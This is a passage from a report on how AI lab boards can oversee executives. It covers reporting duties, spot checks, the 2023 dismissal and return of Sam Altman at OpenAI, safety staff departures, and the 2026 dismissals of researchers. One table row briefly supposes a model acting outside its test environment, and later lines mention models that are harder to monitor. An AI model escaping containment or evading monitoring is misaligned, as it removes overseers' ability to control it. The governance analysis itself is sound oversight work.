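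The board can start by naming two or three employees, such as the heads of safety testing and security, who report directly to its safety committee as well as to their managers. They should meet the committee every month and be free to call its chair at any time. Their pay and any dismissal should also require the committee's approval, because someone whose bonus depends on the chief executive will hesitate to call. Department heads filter news too, so the committee should regularly invite one of the people who ran the tests.

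Part of each board meeting should take place without any executives. Nasdaq requires the independent directors of its listed companies to meet alone regularly, even where a founder controls the votes. If these sessions happen at every meeting, holding one doesn't signal a crisis. Directors can use them to ask every safety manager the same question, such as which decision since the last meeting the manager disagreed with.

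An internal auditor checks whether a company follows its own rules, and good ones report to the board. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, does not. At a lab, the auditor might trace one launch from the first request for tests to the final approval, comparing the dates in the board paper with those in the computer logs. Few auditors could do this alone, so the team needs at least one engineer who has trained large models.

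The committee also needs its own advisers, with a budget that management can't cut. US securities rules let the audit committee of a listed company hire lawyers and experts at the company's expense, and a board can give its safety committee the same power. The committee should choose advisers who aren't hoping for other work from the lab.

#### Events to report within days

A fixed list stops the chief executive from deciding which bad news is important enough to tell the board. The deadlines below are a starting point.

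| Event | Who reports it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold, or testers can't rule it out | Head of safety testing | Two days |
| Management shortens or drops a planned safety test | Head of safety testing | Two days, and always before release |
| An executive overrules a recommendation to delay or change a launch | Whoever made the recommendation | The same day |
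| A model acts outside its test environment, or somebody tries to steal model weights | Head of security | One day |
| A senior safety employee resigns or is dismissed | Head of personnel, with the employee's own account | Three days |
| The company plans a contract with a firm in which an executive or director owns shares | Chief lawyer | Before anyone signs |
| The company sets a date for a major release | Chief executive | Two weeks before release |

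Whoever reports a safety incident should send the report straight to the committee and copy the chief executive, who can add context but can't edit it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Directors should learn of these incidents at least as early as officials do.

The last row of the table is needed because directors can't assume they will be told about a launch. Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI in 2022, has said that its board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The *OpenAI Report Card* gives a recent example for the row about contracts. It says that Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. Directors should know about such a stake before they vote,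 though this example doesn't show that anyone misled the board.

Each month, the people in the middle column should also sign a statement that they have reported everything on the list. Otherwise, a director who receives no reports can't tell whether there was anything to report.

#### Checking one claim at each meeting

Directors can verify a single sentence of a board paper even when they can't verify the whole paper. If a slide reads "All planned biological tests were complete before launch," a director can ask for the original test plan, the dated results and the launch approval, and spend an hour going through them with the engineer who ran the tests. The board should pick the sentence after management has submitted the paper, so that executives have a reason to be careful with every sentence.

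Suppose each paper contains 40 such claims, four of them misleading, and a check would expose any misleading claim. Checking one claim at random has a 10% chance of finding a misleading one, and doing this at each of eight meetings has a 57% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9⁸). If only one claim in each paper is misleading, the chance over eight meetings falls to 18%. Random checks are therefore better at catching a habit of distortion than a single important lie. Directors can improve the odds by choosing some of the claims themselves, especially those that would have delayed a launch if they had been false.

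A wrong claim may be an honest mistake, so the board should record whether each error made the company look better or worse. If honest mistakes were equally likely to do either, five in a row would all make it look better only about 3% of the time. People tend to be optimistic about their own work, so such a run is weaker evidence of dishonesty than that number suggests, but it would still justify checking more than one claim at the next meeting.

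### What the procedure costs

Directors who ask for everything may not read any of it properly. A large lab probably has small security incidents every day, and a committee that receives reports of all of them will miss the serious one. The list of events reported to the committee should stay short, and the committee should drop any item that has produced only trivial reports for a year.

The work also takes time that part-time directors may not have. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that Not For Private Gain raised this concern about OpenAI's committee in 2025, and the California memorandum doesn't specify a staff or budget for the committee. Two or three full-time employees who work for the committee, not management, could read the reports, pull the documents for spot checks and tell the directors which ones to worry about.

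Leaks are more dangerous at a lab than at most companies, because a report on how a model helped testers design a pathogen, or on a flaw in the security protecting its weights, could do real harm if it got out. Directors can read such material in a secure room without taking copies, and they usually need to know only that a test failed and what management did next. But a chief executive can also use secrecy as an excuse to keep information from directors. If management withholds a document from the committee for security reasons, an adviser with the right clearance should read it and confirm that the reason is genuine.

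Lost candour is the hardest drawback to measure. In a 2007 model, the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira showed why a chief executive might tell a strict board less. Directors who know more give better advice but can also interfere more, and the chief executive has to weigh one against the other. In some cases shareholders do better with a friendlier board. Staff lower down in a lab could also become less candid. Testers who know that the word "failed" triggers a call to a director may start writing "inconclusive", and managers may settle difficult questions aloud to avoid leaving a record.

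In the model, the board gets its information from the chief executive. Direct reporting lines, logs and an auditor make the board less dependent on the chief executive's candour, but they can't replace it, because a chief executive knows about plans and doubts that appear in no log. How directors respond to the first few reports will affect whether people keep reporting. If a tester reports a failed test and the committee summons the chief executive that evening, the next tester may well describe a failure as inconclusive. People will probably keep reporting if the committee instead thanks the tester, asks two questions and lets management fix the problem.

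## Investigating a chief executive: OpenAI's board in 2023

By the autumn of 2023, several of OpenAI's directors doubted what their chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling them, but had few established ways to check it. On 17 November they dismissed him, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Five days later he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

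*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) lists the six directors at the time. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chair, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outside directors.

Much of what outsiders know about the board's reasons comes from depositions and testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which the judge dismissed in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late. Nearly every witness had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats, and Altman was defending his job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023, now runs a competing company, as does Sutskever. But Sutskever still owns a stake in OpenAI and thinks OpenAI is probably paying his lawyers, so his criticism of Altman, unlike his criticism of the old board, goes against his financial interest.

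### What the directors had heard

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She had first said this publicly in 2024, according to Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for the Verge, reported that Toner was unsurprised because she was used to the board knowing little. She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

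Management may not have thought of ChatGPT as news for the board, since few people at OpenAI expected it to matter much. It put a chat window on technology that customers could already use. That would excuse one failure to inform the board, but not the habit that the directors describe. They also complained that Altman had not told them about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of decisions where appropriate.

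A more serious allegation concerned the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had said a new model could skip this review. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". *OpenAI Musk v Altman Mira Murati* (2026) reports that she sent the model through the review anyway, to be safe.

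The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, and reports of the trial differ on how India was involved. According to an account on Sarkari Forms, McCauley said that Altman had made the false claim about legal advice before GPT-4 Turbo's launch there. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes a different incident, a test of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had reviewed it. An investigator would have to check separately whether Altman told the truth and whether somebody skipped a safety step, since the latter could have happened without Altman saying anything false.

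In October 2023, Toner published the paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write this, and at least once supported removing her. McCauley testified that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. Directors can check such an allegation by talking to each other, so it was probably among their better-founded complaints. Altman later said that he could have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). He did not admit deception in that statement.

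### The 52-page memo

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which became possible after several directors left. When he told the outside directors about his concerns, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He believes D'Angelo made the request.

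Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo to the three outside directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

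Most of the screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from Murati. The table shows how Sutskever knew some of what he wrote.

| Allegation | How Sutskever knew | Who else could have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported legal advice about reviewing GPT-4 Turbo | Murati told him and supplied screenshots | Kwon, and the safety board's own records |
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out | Murati told him what another executive, Brad Lightcap, had told her | Lightcap, and Y Combinator's partners |
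| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati criticised him | Murati's screenshots and account | Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |
| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would run | He heard his own half directly | Pachocki |

Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to Kwon, Lightcap or Yoon about these matters. It hadn't occurred to him, he said, and he "fully believed" Murati. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he said he thought he knew at the time. The Y Combinator claim shows the risk of relying on unchecked accounts. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, said in 2024 that nobody had fired Altman and that Y Combinator had asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI.

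If one person supplied most of the dozen allegations in a memo, the memo is closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. Its value then depends largely on how reliable that person is and how fully she told the story. The later testimony has the same weakness. McCauley was probably repeating what had come from Murati when she told the court about the GPT-4 Turbo episode, so her account adds little to Murati's own.

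None of this means that Murati was wrong. She has since repeated the central allegation under oath, and she knew first-hand what Altman and Kwon had each told her. The outside directors had also spoken to her. The memo suggested interviewing other people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever does not know whether anyone did. He concluded from the episode that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation", a lesson that would have been useful in 2023.

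### Dismissal, revolt and return

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Altman the next day. According to Lopatto (2026), he warned that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos and called this "a terrible way to execute it". They replied that it was too late to stop. Brockman, who lost his board seat, quit the same day.

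The board had not settled on a successor. Toner testified that Murati didn't want to serve as interim chief executive unless the directors could "legitimize" their decision. Murati said she pressed them for a fuller justification. By Sunday the directors had replaced her with Emmett Shear, whom she called "rando twitch guy" in a text to Altman. Shear had previously run the streaming service Twitch.

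That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it and that practical obstacles soon ended the idea. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the merger and remembered Toner as the most supportive of the other directors. This is one person's recollection two years later. Still, a board that has just dismissed its chief executive over trust will struggle to explain why it is talking to a competitor the next day.

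On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, said it would hire Altman and Brockman. Nearly 670 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned, and within days the total passed 750. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

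The letter is good evidence that the board had lost the staff's support, but it reveals little about whether Altman had been honest with the directors. Most of the people who signed it had never seen the memo and had only a vague public statement to go on. Many of them also liked Altman, and they were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Murati testified that Altman had a habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", but also that she wanted him to stay because the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". These positions can be consistent, since someone can want a boss to behave better without wanting him dismissed. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She said Murati had been "remarkably passive" and uninterested in telling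 her own team that her conversations with the board had helped to cause the dismissal.

### Altman's account

Altman denies that he lied to the board. At the trial, he would not accept that the directors had fired him for lying and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice. He testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Newsday, 2026). When Musk's lawyer said that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

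Miscommunication could plausibly explain some incidents. A chief executive who moves fast, dislikes conflict and talks to many people a day will leave some of them with different impressions. Miscommunication is a weaker explanation for the GPT-4 Turbo episode, where Altman allegedly made a specific claim about what the lawyers had said, though he might have misunderstood Kwon or remembered a casual remark as a clearance. Toner told the court that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single cause. A pattern can be stronger evidence than any one incident, but only if the incidents withstand scrutiny, and the directors hadn't asked Altman to explain them.

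### The WilmerHale review

The new board appointed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review Altman's dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

WilmerHale's findings, as summarised by OpenAI, were more mixed than that outcome suggests. The firm found that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, and that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons. The directors had acted within their discretion and had not expected to destabilise the company, but the firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance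 to respond.

That last phrase could describe a chief executive who had done almost nothing wrong, or one whose conduct would have justified dismissal without requiring it. The finding about the public statement establishes that the directors sincerely believed Altman hadn't been candid with them, but the summary includes no finding on whether they were right.

WilmerHale also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. This finding is about the directors' motives, not about whether OpenAI's products were safe or its safety reviews worked. The distinction explains most of the apparent conflict with the later testimony, since directors can be alarmed that somebody misled them about a safety review without thinking the model was dangerous.

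OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI published a summary but not the investigation report. The summary is under 500 words long and does not describe a single incident. It says WilmerHale briefed the committee several times but does not mention a written report, although OODA Loop refers to one. Confidentiality is a decent reason not to publish everything, because employees speak more freely to lawyers who promise it, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't list the main allegations and say which ones the evidence supported. Toner and McCauley responded to the summary by stating that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", and added that they had told the investigators this.

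The review's other weakness is that Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had both joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. The employees' letter had asked for Taylor by name, and Altman had taken part in that weekend's bargaining over who would sit on the new board. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence, and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, was still a director when the board unanimously endorsed him. The review may well have been fair, but a finding that Altman had to go would have meant undoing the agreement that put Taylor and Summers on the board, and probably facing the same revolt again. Its reassuring conclusions therefore deserve less weight than they would have from a committee without this problem, while criticism of Altman's return, had there been any, would have deserved somewhat more.

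### A procedure for the next board

Sutskever said the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Most of the steps the directors missed are ordinary ones in any workplace investigation:

1. Preserve the records before anyone confronts the executive. An outside lawyer should secure messages, launch approvals and review logs, and stop automatic deletion. The board should also keep a dated copy of every memo it receives. A disappearing email protects against leaks, but directors may later need to prove what they knew.
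2. Hire lawyers who work only for the independent directors. A company's own lawyers normally report to the executive, and at OpenAI one of them was a witness. Toner said that after the dismissal a company lawyer tried to pressure her, as Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported. The directors should also declare their own links to rivals and to the people making the complaint.
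3. List each allegation separately, with the name of everyone who saw or heard the event. Interview those people one at a time and ask them for documents. If an allegation has no first-hand witness, leave it out or mark it as a rumour.
4. Put the allegations to the executive, with the documents, and allow a few days for an answer. Then check the answer with the same care.
5. Write down a finding on each allegation: established, probable, unresolved or unfounded. Decide what to do about the executive only after that.
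6. Choose a successor who has read the findings, accepts them and will defend the decision in front of staff. If the best candidate refuses, the board has learned something important while it can still change its plan.
7. Draft the public explanation, along with the versions for staff, investors and main suppliers, and have the lawyers clear at least one concrete example.
8. Work out what happens if half the researchers threaten to leave and the largest investor takes the executive's side.

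Sutskever most wanted to avoid the fourth step, and his worry was reasonable. A chief executive who learns of an inquiry can lobby directors, pressure witnesses and alter the record. That risk is a good reason to finish the first three steps quietly and then move fast, but not to avoid asking him altogether. If Altman had produced a message from Kwon saying that the model needed no review, one of the most serious allegations would have collapsed, and it was much better for the directors to find that out before the blog post than after it.

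Besides being inexperienced, the directors had a reason to hurry. They had four votes against two. If Altman had succeeded in removing Toner, they would have had three, and one new director friendly to him could have deadlocked the board. WilmerHale's inquiry took three months, and nobody could have kept one that size secret for so long. But the directors didn't need a review of 30,000 documents. Two outside lawyers could probably have tested the five or six worst allegations in a couple of weeks, starting with a call to Kwon.

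A better process might not have saved the decision. Microsoft would still have offered jobs to Altman's supporters, and the staff would still have had shares to sell. Directors can have full legal control of a nonprofit and still lose if its staff and computing power can move to another company. Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying in effect that this could be consistent with its mission. That is a defensible reading of the charter, but the board needed those executives' support, and the remark probably didn't help. Murati is the strongest reason to think a better process could have changed the outcome. She already shared many of the board's complaints and was asking for a justification she could use. With written findings and a concrete example, she might have supported the decision instead of being the first to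 sign the letter.

If the eighth step shows that the board can't survive dismissing the executive, it can still take smaller measures. For instance, it could require that any claim of legal clearance reach the directors in writing from the lawyer who gave it. It could also remove the executive from the board, or issue a written warning that specifies which further breach would lead to dismissal. A board that remains in place can enforce these measures, even if they sound weak compared with a firing, whereas most of the directors who fired Altman were gone within a week.

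### Candour and safety priorities

The 2023 evidence is mainly about candour, which is a separate question from whether a chief executive puts safety ahead of speed. For example, one who misleads colleagues about office politics could still hold back a dangerous model, and one who is honest with the board could be telling it that speed comes first. The evidence on candour is fairly substantial. Two outside directors, the chief scientist and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, all described the same kind of behaviour, and Murati had complained to Altman in writing about his management in September 2022, long before anyone was thinking about a trial. Their accounts overlap and partly share a source, so they carry less weight than four independent accounts but more than one.

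There is much less evidence about Altman's safety priorities. The most relevant is the GPT-4 Turbo episode. If Altman invented legal advice so that the model could skip its review, he put speed ahead of a safeguard in private, where he had no audience to impress, and that would be strong evidence about his real priority. Kwon's account of the conversation would do much to settle whether he did. Without it, nobody can rule out a misunderstanding, and the model went through the review in the end. Musk's lawyer nevertheless argued at trial that Altman had released it without one. According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's side paid at least $300,000, testified on that assumption that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. His principle seems right, but the assumption conflicts with what Murati said.

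Murati also wrote in her 2022 document that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue and that, in Altman's view, "it didn't matter how we got to this number". This was part of a complaint about constant changes of direction, and is less damning in that context. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related". Years earlier, during the negotiations with Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had asked Altman more directly, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked about his political goals, and Altman told the court that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. Their question shows that they doubted his motives, but it isn't evidence of what he would have done with a dangerous model.

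Candour matters even to a board that cares only about safety, because it affects how far the board can rely on everything else the chief executive says. McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Once they had those doubts, they could have learned very little from a briefing that all the safety tests had gone well, even if it was true.

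To learn about Altman's priorities, the directors would have needed a different inquiry. They could have asked the Deployment Safety Board for a list of every model due for review that year, with the date it received each one, the planned launch date, and the name of anyone who had asked for an exemption or a shorter review. Five requests to skip the review, all from the same office and all in the week before a launch, would be much harder to explain as a misunderstanding than a single disputed conversation about one model.

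## Learning from employees and protecting those who speak

OpenAI's directors relied on one executive, Mira Murati, for much of their 2023 case against Sam Altman. A board can avoid depending on one person by asking many employees the same questions, starting long before a crisis. It then has to account for employees' reasons for staying quiet, exaggerating or leaving.

### What staff see and what skews their accounts

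Employees see things that directors rarely do. An engineer knows whether a test finished and who wanted it to end early, and a manager hears how the chief executive reacts when a safety check threatens a launch date. But each employee sees only part of the company. A tester whose objection was overruled may not know that the executive had reassuring results from another team.

Employees also hear what leaders say in private. Jacob Coxon helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. In his resignation post, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that many executives sound measured in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, some critics are wrong to suspect that these executives exaggerate the danger to promote their products. But the executives are also building something that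 frightens them, so an overseer still has to find out whether competition really leaves them no choice.

Money gives staff a reason to keep quiet. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees were about to become extremely rich, and people about to sell shares have little wish to alarm investors. Once they can sell, money can make it easier for them to leave. Companies commonly bar staff from selling for about six months after listing their shares. If Anthropic did so, a wave of resignations in spring 2027 might mean only that people could finally afford to leave.

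Loyalty to colleagues or to the company's mission also keeps people quiet, while somebody who has just lost a promotion or a job may describe ordinary disagreements as scandals. Departures skew employee surveys too. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 safety researchers think its leaders are reckless. If 20 of them quit and the lab replaces them with people who think the leaders are fine, the next survey will find 10 worried researchers instead of 30, even though the leaders haven't changed.

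### Surveys, exit interviews and reporting lines

An outside firm can survey staff twice a year, with the same wording each time, and send the results directly to the board's safety committee. Factual questions work best because the answers depend less on the employee's mood. For example, "Has anyone asked you to shorten a safety test in the past three months?" is better than "Do our leaders care about safety?" For comparison, the firm should also survey the teams that make models more capable, because low morale across the whole company is weak evidence about safety.

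The committee needs to know how many people didn't answer. If 60 of 100 safety staff respond and nine say somebody asked them to shorten a test, the true number could be from nine to 49.

Anonymity is hard to protect in a small team because a manager can often guess who wrote what. One remedy is to ask a yes-or-no question and have each person flip a coin in private, answering "yes" on heads whatever the truth and honestly on tails. If 60 of 100 people say yes, about 50 of them did so because they flipped heads. That leaves about ten yeses among the 50 or so honest answers, or 20%, and nobody can tell whose they were. With only 100 people, though, the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points or more.

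A company's personnel department, which reports to the chief executive, usually conducts exit interviews. A director or an outside lawyer should interview departing safety staff instead, asking which decision troubled them most, who else was present and whether any document records it. A second interview a year later is worthwhile, because by then the person may have sold their shares and stopped being angry.

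Employees who stay also need a way to reach the committee. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former lab employees asked companies for four commitments, which AI for Less Suffering summarises. Companies would not use contracts to stop people criticising them over risks, would set up a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns, and would support open criticism. They also would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The last commitment is the hardest for a lab to accept, because an employee could wrongly decide that the other channels had failed and publish something dangerous.

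### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, silence from former OpenAI employees was almost useless as evidence. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and threatened those who refused with the loss of their vested equity, which is pay they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth.

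Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause allowing it to, and that the clause embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. Executives sign many documents, so his signature doesn't prove that he read the clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from their promise not to disparage the company. That OpenAI had never taken back equity is a weak defence, because the threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out.

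Like OpenAI, Anthropic had some severance agreements that barred criticism of the company. It acknowledged this in July 2024 and said it would not enforce those terms against anyone raising safety concerns. An overseer should ask what a former employee signed before drawing any conclusion from that person's silence.

### How to read a resignation

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities. Ilya Sutskever, his co-leader, left the same week and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. They ran the same team, so at least one of their statements is a poor guide to what the team's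 members saw. Leike's criticism has more support, because several other people described the team's trouble getting compute.

About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). That figure probably comes from Kokotajlo's estimate, so it adds little to his account. It also needs to be compared with departures from other teams, because people outside safety leave too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI lost its revenue chief in the same summer as its heads of safety systems and ethics.

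Suppose 12% of a lab's staff leave each year. If ten of the 40 people on its safety team leave in a year, chance alone would produce at least that many departures only about 2% of the time. Three departures from a team of ten is a higher rate, but chance would produce at least that many about 11% of the time. Friends also tend to leave together, so clusters are more common than these figures suggest. Labs don't usually publish departure rates by team, but a director can get them from payroll, and directors of different labs could have an outside firm compare their figures.

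Where people go after leaving also matters. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both went to Anthropic, which builds the same kind of technology, so their objection was presumably to OpenAI and not to building advanced AI. Coxon had worked at both companies, and AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that he left the industry, so no rival was paying him to criticise his old employers. He had also worked on making models more capable, where people have the least professional reason to want a slowdown.

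#### Specific claims and general disappointment

A board can check a decision more easily when a departing employee describes it precisely. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He may be right, but a director can't investigate a warning that general. A month later Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, resigned and made a narrower complaint. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026), she wrote that the company had not deliberated enough before agreeing to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Directors could check that claim against the dates of the meetings and drafts.

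David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026) and resigned after three and a half years. He argued in the Atlantic that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care. He also wrote that fixing problems after they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as models become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. It is hard to test whether a culture is "broken", but a board could ask Robinson which of the 12 launches should have waited, and what each should have waited for.

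Former employees are less reliable on motives. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, wrote that year that the company's complaints about SB 1047 did not seem to be in good faith. They knew OpenAI well, but neither could know what Altman was thinking. A policy memo from that time would be better evidence of his motives.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026 after a reorganisation. He accused nobody, and his silence could mean almost anything. A memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, is more informative. Chen told staff that release cycles had become much shorter and that coordinating safety work was harder than ever (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026)). He was arguing for merging safety with research, but he was also acknowledging, to colleagues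 who would know if he were wrong, that faster releases were straining the safety work.

Leaders' decisions about teams are more direct evidence of their priorities than anyone's resignation. The Next Web lists three safety teams that OpenAI disbanded between May 2024 and February 2026. If merging teams brings safety staff closer to launch decisions, as OpenAI says, those staff should delay or change at least as many launches as before.

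Critics who keep their jobs avoid some of these problems. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Both comments appear in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Neither man could have been retaliating for a dismissal, and both spoke while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But a reputation for candour helps Anthropic recruit, so its leaders' tolerance of such remarks is only moderate evidence in their favour. The evidence would be stronger if an employee criticised a particular decision by Dario Amodei and kept their influence.

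### The dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). A week later it called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It gave no further details.

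The researchers replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They deny wrongdoing and describe events that someone with access to OpenAI's records could check.

| Subject | The researchers' account | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack | It was his job, and he followed policies that OpenAI was still writing | Dated versions of the policies; METR's copies of the messages |
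| Balesni's work with other labs on keeping models' reasoning readable | He checked with his managers, worked with directors and executives, and removed sensitive details | The documents he sent; those managers and directors |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had it for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes | IT requests and access logs |
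| A leak to The Information about models that are harder to monitor | None of them was the source | Perhaps nothing, since journalists protect sources |

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also mentions rumours about a shared board-level memo, which the researchers say OpenAI never raised with them.

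Outsiders cannot tell what the three researchers sent or what the rules were that week. OpenAI may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the information it wants to protect. A lab also has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks details of its models, even if they meant well. But if OpenAI was still writing the rules, as the researchers say, dismissal was a severe response to a misjudgement.

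There is a precedent from 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that his supposed leak was a document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, after removing sensitive details, and that colleagues often did this. The two episodes could reflect hostility to safety staff, or a strict rule that safety staff break more often because their work involves more outsiders.

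OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could tell these explanations apart by asking for every case in the past two years in which an employee shared internal material without permission. If product staff received warnings for similar conduct and safety staff lost their jobs, the company's explanation would look weak. The committee can start by checking Balesni's claim that he discussed his work with board members, which is easy because those members already know whether he did.

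The dismissals can discourage others, whatever the reason for them. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to do things that had been a normal part of the job a week earlier. A leader who wanted to enforce confidentiality without causing this fear could publish clear rules on working with outside evaluators, as the researchers asked. Whether OpenAI publishes such rules is better evidence of its intentions than its October statement.

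### What the "Pacing the Frontier" signatures show

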